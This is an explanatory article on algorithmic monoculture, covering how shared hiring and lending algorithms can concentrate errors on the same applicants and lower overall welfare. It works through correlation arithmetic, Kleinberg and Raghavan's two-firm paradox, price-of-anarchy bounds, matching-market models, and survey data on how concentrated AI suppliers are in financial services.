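# Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization

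## What it means for many decision-makers to share an algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is the state in which many decision-makers, such as employers, lenders, and universities, rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms built from the same parts. The usual example comes from hiring. A woman sends her résumé to ten companies that all use the same screening software. The software gives it a low score, and none of them calls her for an interview. If the score is wrong, all ten companies have made the same mistake. Ten recruiters reading the résumé separately might well have made that mistake at three or four of the companies, but probably not at all ten.

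In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They call the wider pattern outcome homogenization, in which the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker more often than the separate failure rates would predict.

Human recruiters also agree with each other, but only loosely. Companies with the same needs look for the same candidates, and managers with the same prejudices reject the same people. But in a field study by Kline and co-workers, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant rejected by one firm out of bias had a fair chance of finding the next firm less biased. Some applicants also should be rejected everywhere, such as a would-be lawyer who never passed the bar exam. Repeated rejections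 therefore don't prove that employers share an algorithm, or that any of them made a mistake.

Researchers define monoculture in two ways. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the strict definition, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues also include different systems built in similar ways, for instance because they were trained on the same data or started from the same general-purpose model. The opposite case, in which each decision-maker uses its own separately built algorithm, is called polyculture.

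The choice of definition changes what needs proving. Under the strict definition, homogeneous outcomes follow almost by logic. If every company runs the same deterministic program on the same résumé with the same hiring criteria, every company gets the same answer. Whether shared parts lead to shared mistakes is an open question under the broad definition. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "component-sharing hypothesis" for the idea that they do, and their experiments gave it mixed support. Real markets mostly fall between the two definitions. A vendor may adjust its product for each client, and a client may weigh the vendor's score against other information, so two companies with the same supplier can still disagree about an applicant.

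### Three different worries

People who object to monoculture may have any of three things in mind, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most familiar worry is that a shock will change conditions in a way the shared algorithm handles badly, and everyone who uses it will make bad decisions at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the usual account as a trade-off, in which a more accurate shared algorithm gives better decisions on average in normal conditions but much worse ones when something unexpected happens.

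Kleinberg and Raghavan doubted that the trade-off was real, and this led them to the less obvious worry that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock. In their model, two firms compete for the same candidates. Each firm does better by adopting the more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their own less accurate, independent judgments.

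Another concern, shown in the résumé example, is that failures pile up on the same applicants and lock them out of the market. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this as a significant concern, but they model losses to the firms, while Bommasani and colleagues count losses to the people the firms judge.

These problems can occur separately. An outage at a shared supplier can halt every application in the country for a day without singling anyone out. A shared screening tool can reject the same good candidates year after year while the average quality of hires stays the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn against assuming that harm to some unlucky applicants is offset by better decisions for everyone else, because in their model a monoculture can harm particular applicants and lower the average quality of hiring at the same time.

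### Where the idea came from

The word "monoculture" comes from biology, where it means a population of a single kind of organism, such as a field planted with one crop. A pathogen that would kill only some members of a varied population can wipe out a monoculture.

Computer security took over the analogy, with viruses and intruders in the role of the pathogen, and the people who looked hardest at it there came away with a more complicated view. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to run virtually the same operating system and applications on all its desktop machines. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gathered a workshop of experts to ask whether this was dangerous. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit. Some exploit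 mistakes in how an administrator set up a machine. Uniformity helps against these, because experts can lock down one standard configuration with a care that nobody could spend on thousands of different ones. Other attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and uniformity makes these worse, because one discovered flaw opens every machine. (There are also attacks on the trust that machines place in each other, which the workshop thought needed a defence of their own.)

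The workshop participants advised going ahead with the uniform desktops and then adding artificial diversity, meaning automatic, random changes to details such as where a program keeps its data in memory. These changes don't affect the program's behaviour, but they break attacks that depend on those details. The protection is only probabilistic, and an attack that would have broken in tends to crash the program instead. The advice also rested on the belief, for which the participants had no data, that set-up mistakes were the main source of vulnerability. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, still concluded that the standard warning about software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

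The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a more basic objection to the crop analogy in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Potatoes in South America come in hundreds of varieties, but an organisation that wants diverse computers will realistically buy two operating systems, and he judged that "two is little better than one". He added that one system run by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each of them less well.

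The analogy later spread from computer security to credit scoring. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared lenders to farmers with a single crop: "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". These precedents all involve an outside shock, such as a blight, a worm or a recession, that hits everyone who shares a weakness. They give little reason to expect worse decisions when there is no shock, or the same applicants losing out repeatedly, so those two concerns need separate arguments.

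### Independence and correlation in numbers

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. That 10% is the individual failure rate, the rate at which one decision-maker fails when taken alone. If the employers' mistakes are independent, then knowing that one of them got an applicant wrong gives no hint about the other two, and the chance that all three reject her is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the employers use one identical tool, the chance is 10%, because whoever fails once fails three times. For 1,000 suitable applicants who each apply to all three employers, the expected numbers are these:

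| Suitable applicants wrongly rejected by | Three independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| no employer | 729 | 900 |
| exactly one | 243 | 0 |
| exactly two | 27 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 100 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 300 | 300 |

Both columns contain 300 wrongful rejections, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find no difference between the columns. The shared tool leaves more applicants with no wrongful rejections, 900 against 729, so it would be the better choice if the only aim were to minimise the number of people who are ever wrongly rejected. But much of the literature is about the fourth row, because an applicant rejected by all three employers has no chances left, while someone wrongly rejected by only one still has two.

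Most real systems are neither independent nor identical, and for two of them there is a simple formula for the cases in between. Write 1 when a system fails a case and 0 when it doesn't, and let p be the failure rate of each system. The 1s and 0s of each system then have variance p(1−p). The error correlation r is the covariance of the two systems' failures divided by that variance, and the covariance is the chance that both fail minus p². Rearranging gives

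chance that both fail = p² + r·p(1−p).

This equals p² when r = 0, the independent case, and p when r = 1, the identical case. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, more than five times the independent rate of 1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles joint failure, to 1.9%. If each system tends to succeed where the other fails, the correlation is negative and joint failure drops below p². With three or more systems, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the chance that all of them fail together.

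The same correlation multiplies joint failures by a larger factor when the systems are more accurate. If two systems each fail on 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in 10,000 cases. With r = 0.5, both fail on about 50 in 10,000. Better accuracy still reduces joint failures, but by a smaller factor than independence would predict.

Two systems' failures can be positively correlated even if the systems share nothing, because both will tend to fail on the harder cases. Suppose 80% of applicants are easy to judge, so that any reasonable tool fails 5% of them, and the other 20% have unusual careers, so that any tool fails 30%. Each tool's overall failure rate is again 10%. If two tools are built independently and their mistakes are independent within each group, both will fail the same 2% of applicants. That is twice what independence across the whole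 pool would give, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. All of this correlation comes from case difficulty (how likely a typical system is to fail a given case). A common cause, meaning a shared component that makes several systems fail together, would add to it. To attribute a correlation to sharing, one first has to subtract the effect of difficulty.

One argument from computer security is that a single well-maintained system can be better than several neglected ones. Similarly, sharing an algorithm raises r but may also lower p, because everyone's effort goes into one tool. If two independent tools each fail 10% of applicants, they both fail 1% of them, so a shared tool does as well on joint failures only if its own failure rate is 1% or less. To match three such tools, it would need a rate of 0.1% or less. If the goal is to limit joint failures, a modest gain in accuracy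 is therefore not nearly enough to make up for sharing.

Schneier's remark about two operating systems concerned how many machines a single flaw can reach, and by that measure a second system only cuts the damage from all of them to about half. A second screener with independent errors helps an applicant who needs just one interview much more, cutting her chance of getting none from 10% to 1%.

### How common sharing is

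The best-known figure in hiring comes from HireVue, a vendor of screening tools, which said in 2021 that 700 companies used its products, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a sign that a few vendors dominate the market. They also quote Alex Engler, who wrote in 2021 that five to ten prominent vendors sell enrolment-management algorithms to American colleges and that their methods are "markedly similar". Both figures are old, and neither measures how many applicants the same model assesses at several companies or colleges.

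Finance has better data. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, that asked 118 firms to each name their top three outside providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three most-named model providers received 44% of all mentions in that category, up from 18% in 2022. The top three received 73% of mentions for cloud and 33% for data. Outside suppliers had built a third of all AI applications in use, up from 17% in 2022, and their share reached 65% in human resources departments.

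The two regulators' next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), also found that firms rely heavily on a few suppliers. A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that the three largest providers of models over an API (a connection through which a firm's software calls a model that the supplier runs) accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing providers for 79%. Outside suppliers now account for 39% of AI systems and for 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material to their business. The 54% is not directly comparable with the earlier 44%, because the category changed from models to model APIs. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions also changed,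 and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 full responses out of 196.

These percentages are shares of the supplier relationships that firms listed, not of models or decisions. How often two firms share a supplier also depends on how the top three suppliers divide their 54%. If they split it evenly, two relationships picked at random would involve the same one of the three about 10% of the time. If one supplier held 50 of the 54 points, it would be about 25%. Firms that share a supplier may still use different models, since most suppliers sell several.

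cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* reports an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that three providers controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. An outage at a cloud provider is a shock that stops many firms from working at the same time. But renting computers from the same company does not by itself cause two lenders to misjudge the same borrower.

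Supplier counts can also understate sharing, since firms with different suppliers may still depend on the same data and methods. This is the main point of *The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration risk, where many organisations depend on one supplier, model or infrastructure, from correlation risk, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architectures or decision rules. This distinction is close to the one between the strict and broad definitions of monoculture. Correlation risk is harder to notice because there may be no single breakdown, only similar complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits at organisations with no obvious link. A company that uses several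 AI suppliers may therefore get a false sense of security, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The interviews are good evidence that an insurer with money at stake takes the problem seriously. They don't provide an estimate of r, which would require running different systems on the same cases and counting the mistakes they share.

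## How a better shared ranking can lead to worse hiring overall

In a deliberately simple model, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that firms can lose by sharing a better algorithm. Two firms each want to fill one job from the same pool of candidates. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm has only a ranking of the candidates, which is roughly right but contains errors.

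Each of two firms can get its ranking of applicants from its own recruiter or from a vendor. The recruiters make their errors independently. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either recruiter's, but the vendor sells the same one to everybody.

The two firms then hire in random order. The first firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates accept any offer they get. Social welfare in this model is the total value of the two people hired.

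Both firms fill their jobs in this set-up. If both buy the vendor's ranking, one hires the vendor's top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. The top candidate on a more accurate list is better on average, so the first hire improves and any loss has to come from the second.

### Why a fresh ranking can beat the runner-up

The result rests on two conditions. Write π and σ for two rankings, π₁ for the value of the candidate that π puts first, π₂ for the value of the one it puts second, and E for an average over all the errors the rankings might contain. The first condition, which Kleinberg and Raghavan call a preference for the first position, concerns two independent rankings of equal accuracy:

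E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

The condition requires that, when the two rankings disagree about who is best, π's top candidate is still worth more on average than π's second choice. Such disagreement is evidence against π's top candidate, since an equally accurate ranking put someone else first.

The second firm does better on average with an independent ranking exactly when, in cases where two rankings disagree about the favourite, a ranking's favourite is worth more on average than its second choice. Once the first firm has hired the favourite on σ, the second firm can take the next name on σ, or it can draw up a fresh ranking π and hire the best person left on that. If π and σ have the same favourite, the second firm gets a runner-up either way, and the choice makes no difference on average. If they disagree, the fresh ranking gives it π's favourite, while σ gives it σ's second choice, who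 is worth as much on average as π's second choice. A hiring committee with two posts to fill faces the same decision. After filling the first post, it could hire its runner-up, or it could meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under some kinds of error, meeting again doesn't help.

The other condition is a preference for weaker competition. Let σ come from a more accurate source than τ, and let π be an independent ranking as accurate as τ. Then

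E[best of π once σ's favourite has gone] < E[best of π once τ's favourite has gone].

A firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a worse ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave good candidates available.

### The theorem and its proof

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm does strictly better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet social welfare is lower when both firms use that shared ranking than when both use their private rankings.

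The proof compares three quantities while the accuracy of the shared ranking rises. Each quantity adds what a firm expects from moving first to what it expects from moving second:

- f, if both firms use the shared ranking;
- g, if the firm uses its private ranking and its rival uses the shared one;
- h, if both firms use private rankings.

When both firms do the same thing, one moves first and the other second, so f and h also equal the social welfare in those two cases.

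The argument compares the expected quality of a firm's hire when both firms use the shared ranking (f), when only its rival does (g), and when neither does (h). If the shared ranking is exactly as accurate as the private ones, f is below g, because a firm that chooses first does equally well with either, while a firm that chooses second behind the shared ranking is assumed to do better with an independent one. If the shared ranking has no errors, f is above g. Both change continuously as the shared ranking improves, so at some accuracy in between they are equal. At that point both are below h, because a firm with a private ranking is assumed to do worse behind a better-informed rival. With a slightly more accurate shared ranking, f is above g but still below h. A firm whose rival uses the shared ranking now wants it too. A firm whose rival uses a private ranking always wants the more accurate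 list, because it is then better informed and shares no errors with its rival. Both firms therefore adopt the shared ranking, and together they hire worse people than when both used private rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer. Each driver saves time by taking the new road, given what the others do, but together they congest the roads leading to it. Closing the new road would help everyone, but no driver gains by avoiding it alone. Similarly, both firms would be better off if the vendor did not exist, but neither gains by cancelling its own subscription.

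### A worked example

To put numbers on this, one needs a rule for how errors get into a ranking. The Mallows model, an old standard in statistics, starts from the true order and counts inversions, meaning pairs of candidates whom a ranking puts the wrong way round. A ranking with d inversions has probability

φ⁻ᵈ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and φ, which is greater than 1, is the accuracy. With φ = 2, each additional inversion halves a ranking's probability. The larger φ is, the more often the ranking comes out right.

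Take three candidates, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. The private rankings have accuracy 2 and the shared one 2.2. The six possible orders then have these probabilities:

| Order | Inversions | Private ranking (accuracy 2) | Shared ranking (accuracy 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
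| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The shared ranking is a little better. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, against 57% for a private ranking. From these probabilities one can work out what a firm expects to get in each situation:

| The firm uses | Its rival uses | Value if it moves first | Value if it moves second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| private | private | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
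| shared | private | 1.478 | 1.085 | 2.563 |
| private | shared | 1.429 | 1.026 | 2.454 |
| shared | shared | 1.478 | 1.000 | 2.478 |

A firm moves first half the time, so its average hire is worth half the sum. If its rival uses a private ranking, the firm should use the shared one, which gives a sum of 2.563 instead of 2.483. If its rival uses the shared ranking, the firm should still use it too, for a sum of 2.478 instead of 2.454. Both firms therefore use the shared ranking, and their two hires are worth 2.478 in total, less than the 2.483 they would get with private rankings. (Rounding makes one sum differ in the last digit.)

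The gap is tiny compared with the difference between hiring at random, which would yield 2, and perfect hiring, which would yield 3. Still, better information lowers the total instead of raising it. The table shows that the first hire's value rises by 0.049, while the second's falls by 0.054.

The second hire's loss can be traced further, to cases where the first firm hires B, the middle candidate, and leaves A, the best one, available. Suppose first that the shared ranking is no better than a private one, with accuracy 2. If B tops the shared list, the other two are ordered either A, C or C, A. These orders differ by one inversion, so the second firm gets A two times out of three. A fresh ranking may also have B between the other two, and the order A, B, C is eight times as likely as C, B, A. This raises the second firm's chance of getting A to 76%. If the first firm hires A or C instead,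 the fresh ranking and the old one do equally well, so the whole advantage of independence in this example comes from the cases where the first firm hires B.

Only the second firm to adopt the shared ranking lowers the total. When one firm adopts it, the total rises from 2.483 to 2.509, the highest of the three arrangements. When the other firm adopts it too, the total drops to 2.478, because the value of that firm's average hire rises by 0.012 while its rival's falls by 0.043.

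With private accuracy at 2, the paradox occurs only when shared accuracy is in a narrow range, between about 2.137 and 2.224. Below this range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better using its private ranking, so the two firms don't both adopt the shared one. Above it, the shared ranking is accurate enough to produce a higher total than private rankings do. The loss is greatest at the bottom of the range, where the total is still less than 1% below the total with private rankings.

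### How much depends on the kind of error

Under the Mallows model the two conditions always hold, so for any candidate values and any accuracy of the private rankings, some more accurate shared ranking makes the two firms jointly worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution, because the model depends only on the order of the candidates, not on how much they differ in value. A Mallows recruiter is as likely to confuse a brilliant candidate with a hopeless one as to confuse two near-equals, provided each pair is adjacent in the true order, whereas real recruiters would presumably confuse the first pair less often.

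Random-utility models take into account how far apart the candidates are in value. The recruiter sees each candidate's true value plus some noise, xᵢ + εᵢ/θ, and ranks the candidates by the result. A higher accuracy θ shrinks the noise. With three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove both conditions for Gaussian noise (the bell curve) and Laplacian noise (which has a sharper peak and fatter tails), again whatever the candidates' values. A fresh ranking helps because, once the first firm has taken the highest scorer on the shared list, everyone left on that list scored below that person. This cap on their scores makes their order less reliable than it would be in a new ranking, where the cap doesn't apply.

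The argument that the second firm does better with an independent ranking can fail for larger pools. With 15 candidates, Laplacian noise and uniformly distributed values, the second firm does better using its rival's ranking than consulting an equally accurate recruiter of its own. As of the 2021 paper, nobody had settled whether the proof for Gaussian noise extends beyond three candidates.

Gumbel noise, which is skewed to one side, gives another standard model, Plackett-Luce, in which sharing a ranking does no harm. A weighted lottery among the remaining candidates fills each place on the list, with candidate i's chance proportional to exp(θxᵢ). Once the top candidate has gone, the next name on the old list and the first name on a new list come from the same lottery. A firm therefore gains nothing from independence itself and should use the most accurate ranking it can get.

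With more unusual kinds of noise, the second condition can fail, and the second firm does better when it picks after a more accurate rival. In one of the paper's examples, the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the noise is usually 1 up or down and very occasionally 10. A more accurate rival is less likely to take the candidate worth 0 by mistake and more likely to take the one worth 2. If it takes the one worth 2, the second firm chooses between 3 and 0 and almost never gets that wrong. After a less accurate rival, the second firm more often has to choose between 3 and 2, and it gets that wrong about a quarter of the time.

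The theorem is therefore a proof that sharing can hurt, and no guide to how often it does. One can check the conditions by simulation for any pool and any kind of noise, but one has to know what the noise is like, and the paper contains no data on the errors that real recruiters and vendors make. It also assumes that private judgments are independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find this implausible. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and separately built algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The more the private rankings' errors correlate, the less a firm gains by keeping its own. (This is an objection from the inside, since Manish Raghavan is also one of the two authors of the original model.)

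With more than two firms, there are computed cases but no general theorem. In one case, three firms choose among four candidates under the Mallows model, with private accuracy 1.75 and shared accuracy 2. All three adopt the shared ranking and get about 0.551 each, compared with 0.552 if they had used private rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also studied five firms that hire in a known order from six candidates. The first firm uses the shared ranking whenever it is more accurate than the firm's own private ranking. If the shared ranking is only slightly more accurate, the other four firms all use their private rankings, and if it is much more accurate, they all use the shared one. Between these extremes, each of the 16 possible patterns of choices among the four firms occurs for some pair of accuracies, including patterns in which successive firms alternate between shared and private rankings.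 A firm's best choice thus depends on which candidates the earlier firms are likely to have hired and which rankings they used.

### How large the loss can be

The losses so far are small, at about 0.2% in the worked example and about the same with three firms. The largest loss given as a percentage is about 4%, in an example with three candidates, Gaussian noise and values spread evenly around zero. But these percentages depend on where zero is set. If the candidates in the worked example are worth 1, 0 and −1 instead of 2, 1 and 0, everyone's choices and the gap between the totals stay the same, but the loss becomes 1.1%.

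Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper also notes that if a candidate's value means productivity minus wages, it can be negative, and one can then build cases in which the best possible social welfare is positive but the welfare that firms actually reach is negative. A small loss can be enough to cause this change of sign. If each firm in the worked example pays its new employee 1.24, private rankings leave the two firms with a joint profit of about 0.003 and the shared ranking leaves them with a joint loss of about 0.002, so the difference is still 0.005. The result also requires that firms be unable to leave the post empty, as a real firm would if it expected to lose money on its hire. The remark does show that no ratio between the best and the actual outcome can serve as a general limit, since the ratio can be anything once one of the two numbers can be zero or less.

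In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that if every candidate is worth at least zero, the price of anarchy is at most 2, so firms choosing selfishly always get at least half of the welfare they could have had. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the best social welfare that any assignment of rankings to firms could achieve, divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. In the worked example, the ratio is 2.509 to 2.478, or about 1.01.

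Their model is broader than the original. It allows any number of firms and rankings, which can be private or shared, and different firms can have access to different rankings. Instead of the two conditions, it requires every ranking to be "stochastically consistent", meaning that if two candidates fill any two given places on the list and everyone else's place is fixed, the better candidate is at least as likely to have the higher place. The standard Mallows model satisfies this, and so do Gaussian and Laplacian noise for any number of candidates.

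The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement by dividing the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups. In the equilibrium, an earlier firm has already hired the people in the first group by the time their employer from the best arrangement takes its turn, while the people in the second group are still available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the equilibrium achieves at least half of that value too, because those people are also hired in it. Otherwise, the second group accounts for more than half. Each firm that hires from the second group in the best arrangement could switch, alone, to the ranking it uses there, and it would hire either the same person or someone higher on that ranking. Consistency ensures that someone higher is at least as good on average. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, these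 firms must already be getting at least as much value as the second group provides.

The limit of 2 cannot be lowered in general. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case that approaches it as the number of firms grows. Two candidates are worth about 1 each, and an enormous number of others are worth nothing. One ranking always puts the better of the two first but orders everyone else at random. Another always places both among the top n, where n is the number of firms. If every firm used the second ranking, both good candidates would be hired. But each firm prefers the first ranking because it guarantees the better candidate to whichever firm chooses first. Every firm therefore uses it, and the other good candidate is almost certainly not hired. Since both rankings are shared, the case shows that firms may all choose the wrong shared ranking, but it does not show whether a choice between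 shared and private rankings can lose half the value.

Without consistency, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In another constructed case, the shared ranking puts one star first and then lists all the worthless candidates ahead of the decent ones. Every firm still prefers the shared ranking because it offers a chance at the star, but with n firms the total value of the hires is (n + 1)/2 times smaller than it would be with private rankings. Kleinberg and colleagues call this example unrealistic, but milder inconsistency is easy to imagine, for instance in a tool that systematically marks down good candidates from one group. They prove a looser limit for such cases. If the chance of the right order is always at least 1 − δ times the chance of the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². This limit is 2 when δ is 0, about 2.6 when it is 0.2, and 5 when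 it is 0.5.

Hedden and Raghavan cite the limit of 2, from the 2025 conference version of the paper, to argue that sharing can do only modest harm to welfare if firms are free to choose. The conclusion may be right, but the limit alone doesn't support it, because it allows a loss of half the value. Better support comes from the known examples with ordinary kinds of noise, which lose a few percent at most. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a poor shared ranking will not last, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the ranking overlooks. The worked example supports this only in part. A firm gains by breaking away if the shared accuracy is below 2.137, but not if it is between 2.137 and 2.224, where market forces keep the firms using the shared ranking.

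### When firms chase the same candidates at the same time

Firms in these models take turns, so the second firm always knows that the first firm's hire is unavailable. Real firms often interview at the same time, and if they share a ranking, they may all interview the same few people. Baek, Bastani and Chen (*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) study this problem, in which the loss comes from unfilled jobs.

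In the model, every firm sees the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's true chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a fixed share of the pool and makes an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers picks one at random. All hires are equally valuable, so social welfare is the number of people who get jobs.

Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of the applicants. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and give the probability of passing an interview, and an applicant who passes one firm's interview would also pass the other's. If both firms naively interview the top 20%, whose average score is 0.9, 18% of the applicants get a job. If the firms instead divide the top 40% between them, whose average score is 0.8, 32% get a job. This division is also an equilibrium, because a firm can expect at most half a hire from interviewing someone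 the other firm is interviewing too, but at least 0.6 of a hire from anyone in the top 40% whom the other firm isn't interviewing.

In equilibrium, a firm may interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second tenth, because its rivals are interviewing those people. The gain over naive selection is greatest when firms can interview few people. As each firm's capacity shrinks towards zero, the gain approaches a factor of N, the number of firms, because N firms that avoid each other's choices fill nearly N times as many jobs as N firms that all want the same person. In numerical tests with evenly spread scores, even a planner who controlled every firm's interviews would have filled less than 15% more jobs than selfish firms did in equilibrium.

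To avoid applicants whom many other firms are interviewing, a firm has to know who those applicants are, and its own hiring records are a poor guide. Suppose a firm hires 10% of the people it interviews from one group of applicants and 15% from another. To have a 90% chance of identifying the better group by counting its hires, it would need to interview 162 people from each, and its rivals would have to keep their behaviour fixed while it did so. Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform should tell firms how many others are interviewing each applicant, and that a platform that can't do so may do more harm than good.

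These losses are far larger than the ones in the turn-taking models, and they have a different cause. The scores in this model contain no errors beyond the luck of the interview, so better accuracy would not fix the problem. But naive selection is an extreme standard of comparison. The model doesn't let firms that failed to hire return to the pool for further rounds, each of which would fill some of the empty posts. Firms may also interview different people without planning to, for example if they prefer graduates of different colleges when choosing among applicants with the same score. In an extension in which all applicants prefer one tier of firms, the less popular firms turn to lower-scoring applicants, and in one example with 15 firms the share of applicants hired rises from 55% to 61%. Baek and colleagues take the shared score as given and don't compare it with separate ones, so their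 factor of N measures the value of coordination among firms that already share an algorithm, not what those firms lost by sharing it. That loss would depend on how far separate rankings would have spread the interviews.

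## Many separate algorithms against one combined algorithm in a large market

In the known examples of turn-taking models with two or three firms and ordinary kinds of noise, the loss from a shared ranking is a few percent at most. The loss can be larger when many firms compete. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg model a market with many firms and a large pool of applicants who also care where they work. They find that a common algorithm leads to worse hires for firms, but the applicants who are hired get jobs they like better.

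### Scores, offers and a cutoff

As in the random-utility models, every applicant has a true value, v, and firms see only a score, v + X, where X is random noise. Under monoculture, each applicant has a single draw of the noise, so their score is the same at every firm. Under polyculture, each firm has its own draw, so someone who applies to 25 firms has 25 different scores. Applicants rank the firms in random order, so no firm is more popular overall. All firms have the same number of jobs, and there are fewer jobs in total than applicants.

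Peng and Garg assume that the market ends up in a stable matching. This is an assignment of applicants to firms in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. If a firm employs someone with a score of 60, and an applicant who scored 70 there would rather work for it than for her present employer, the assignment isn't stable, because those two would get together. In a large market, stable matchings take a simple form. Each firm has a cutoff and makes an offer to everyone who scores above it, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs are at the level where every firm exactly fills its jobs. Since the firms are alike, they all have the same cutoff, P. With m firms, an applicant gets a job if

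v + X > P under monoculture, and

v + (the highest of X₁, …, Xₘ) > P under polyculture.

Under polyculture, one high score anywhere is therefore enough.

### Why the number of people without a job stays the same

The number of people without a job is the same under both systems. It equals the number of applicants minus the number of jobs, because every job gets filled and nobody holds two. In the earlier example of three employers, a shared tool left 100 suitable applicants with no offer and independent tools left one, because each employer's rejection rate was fixed. If the number of jobs is fixed instead, firms with independent scores have to raise the cutoff and reject a larger share of applicants. Each applicant has several chances to clear the cutoff, so firms that didn't raise it would hire more people than they have room for.

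One of Peng and Garg's simulations assumes that true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, noise is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. Under these assumptions, the cutoff with a common score is 0.5. If 25 firms with independent scores used the same cutoff, 96% of applicants would get at least one offer. To hire only half the applicants, the firms would need a cutoff of about 0.96.

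Hedden and Raghavan use this result to dispute the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. They argue that anyone who bases that claim on fixed thresholds has assumed that polyculture comes with more jobs. They allow one exception for hiring, congestion. As Baek and colleagues found, firms that all pursue the same people leave posts empty, and then a common algorithm does reduce the number of people in work. The result also depends on each opportunity going to one person and each person taking only one. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a counterexample, since every jury could name the same best actor, and a common ranking would then leave more actors without a prize.

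Even with a fixed number of jobs, the two systems leave different people jobless. In the example, a common score leaves 25% of the better half of applicants without a job, and weaker applicants take their places. With 25 independent scores, only about 3% of the better half end up jobless. The same number of people are rejected by every firm in both systems, but about nine times as many of them are rejected by mistake under monoculture.

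### Better hires as the number of firms grows

The same assumptions give each applicant's chances exactly:

| True value | Common score: any job, always the first choice | 5 independent firms: any job | 5 independent firms: first choice | 25 independent firms: any job | 25 independent firms: first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | 57% | almost 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 27% | 98% | 14% |
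| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With perfect information, firms would hire all applicants with a true value above 0.5 and no others. Under a common score, an applicant's chance of getting a job rises only gradually with true value, regardless of the number of firms. With independent scores, the rise becomes closer to a sharp step at 0.5 as firms are added. Peng and Garg prove that, in the limit, the chance is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it, if very large errors are rare enough.

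The step appears because the highest of many noise draws is nearly the same for every applicant. The highest of 25 draws between −0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.46 and seldom falls far below that, so adding it to each applicant's value hardly changes their order. The firms therefore benefit from each other's judgments without exchanging information.

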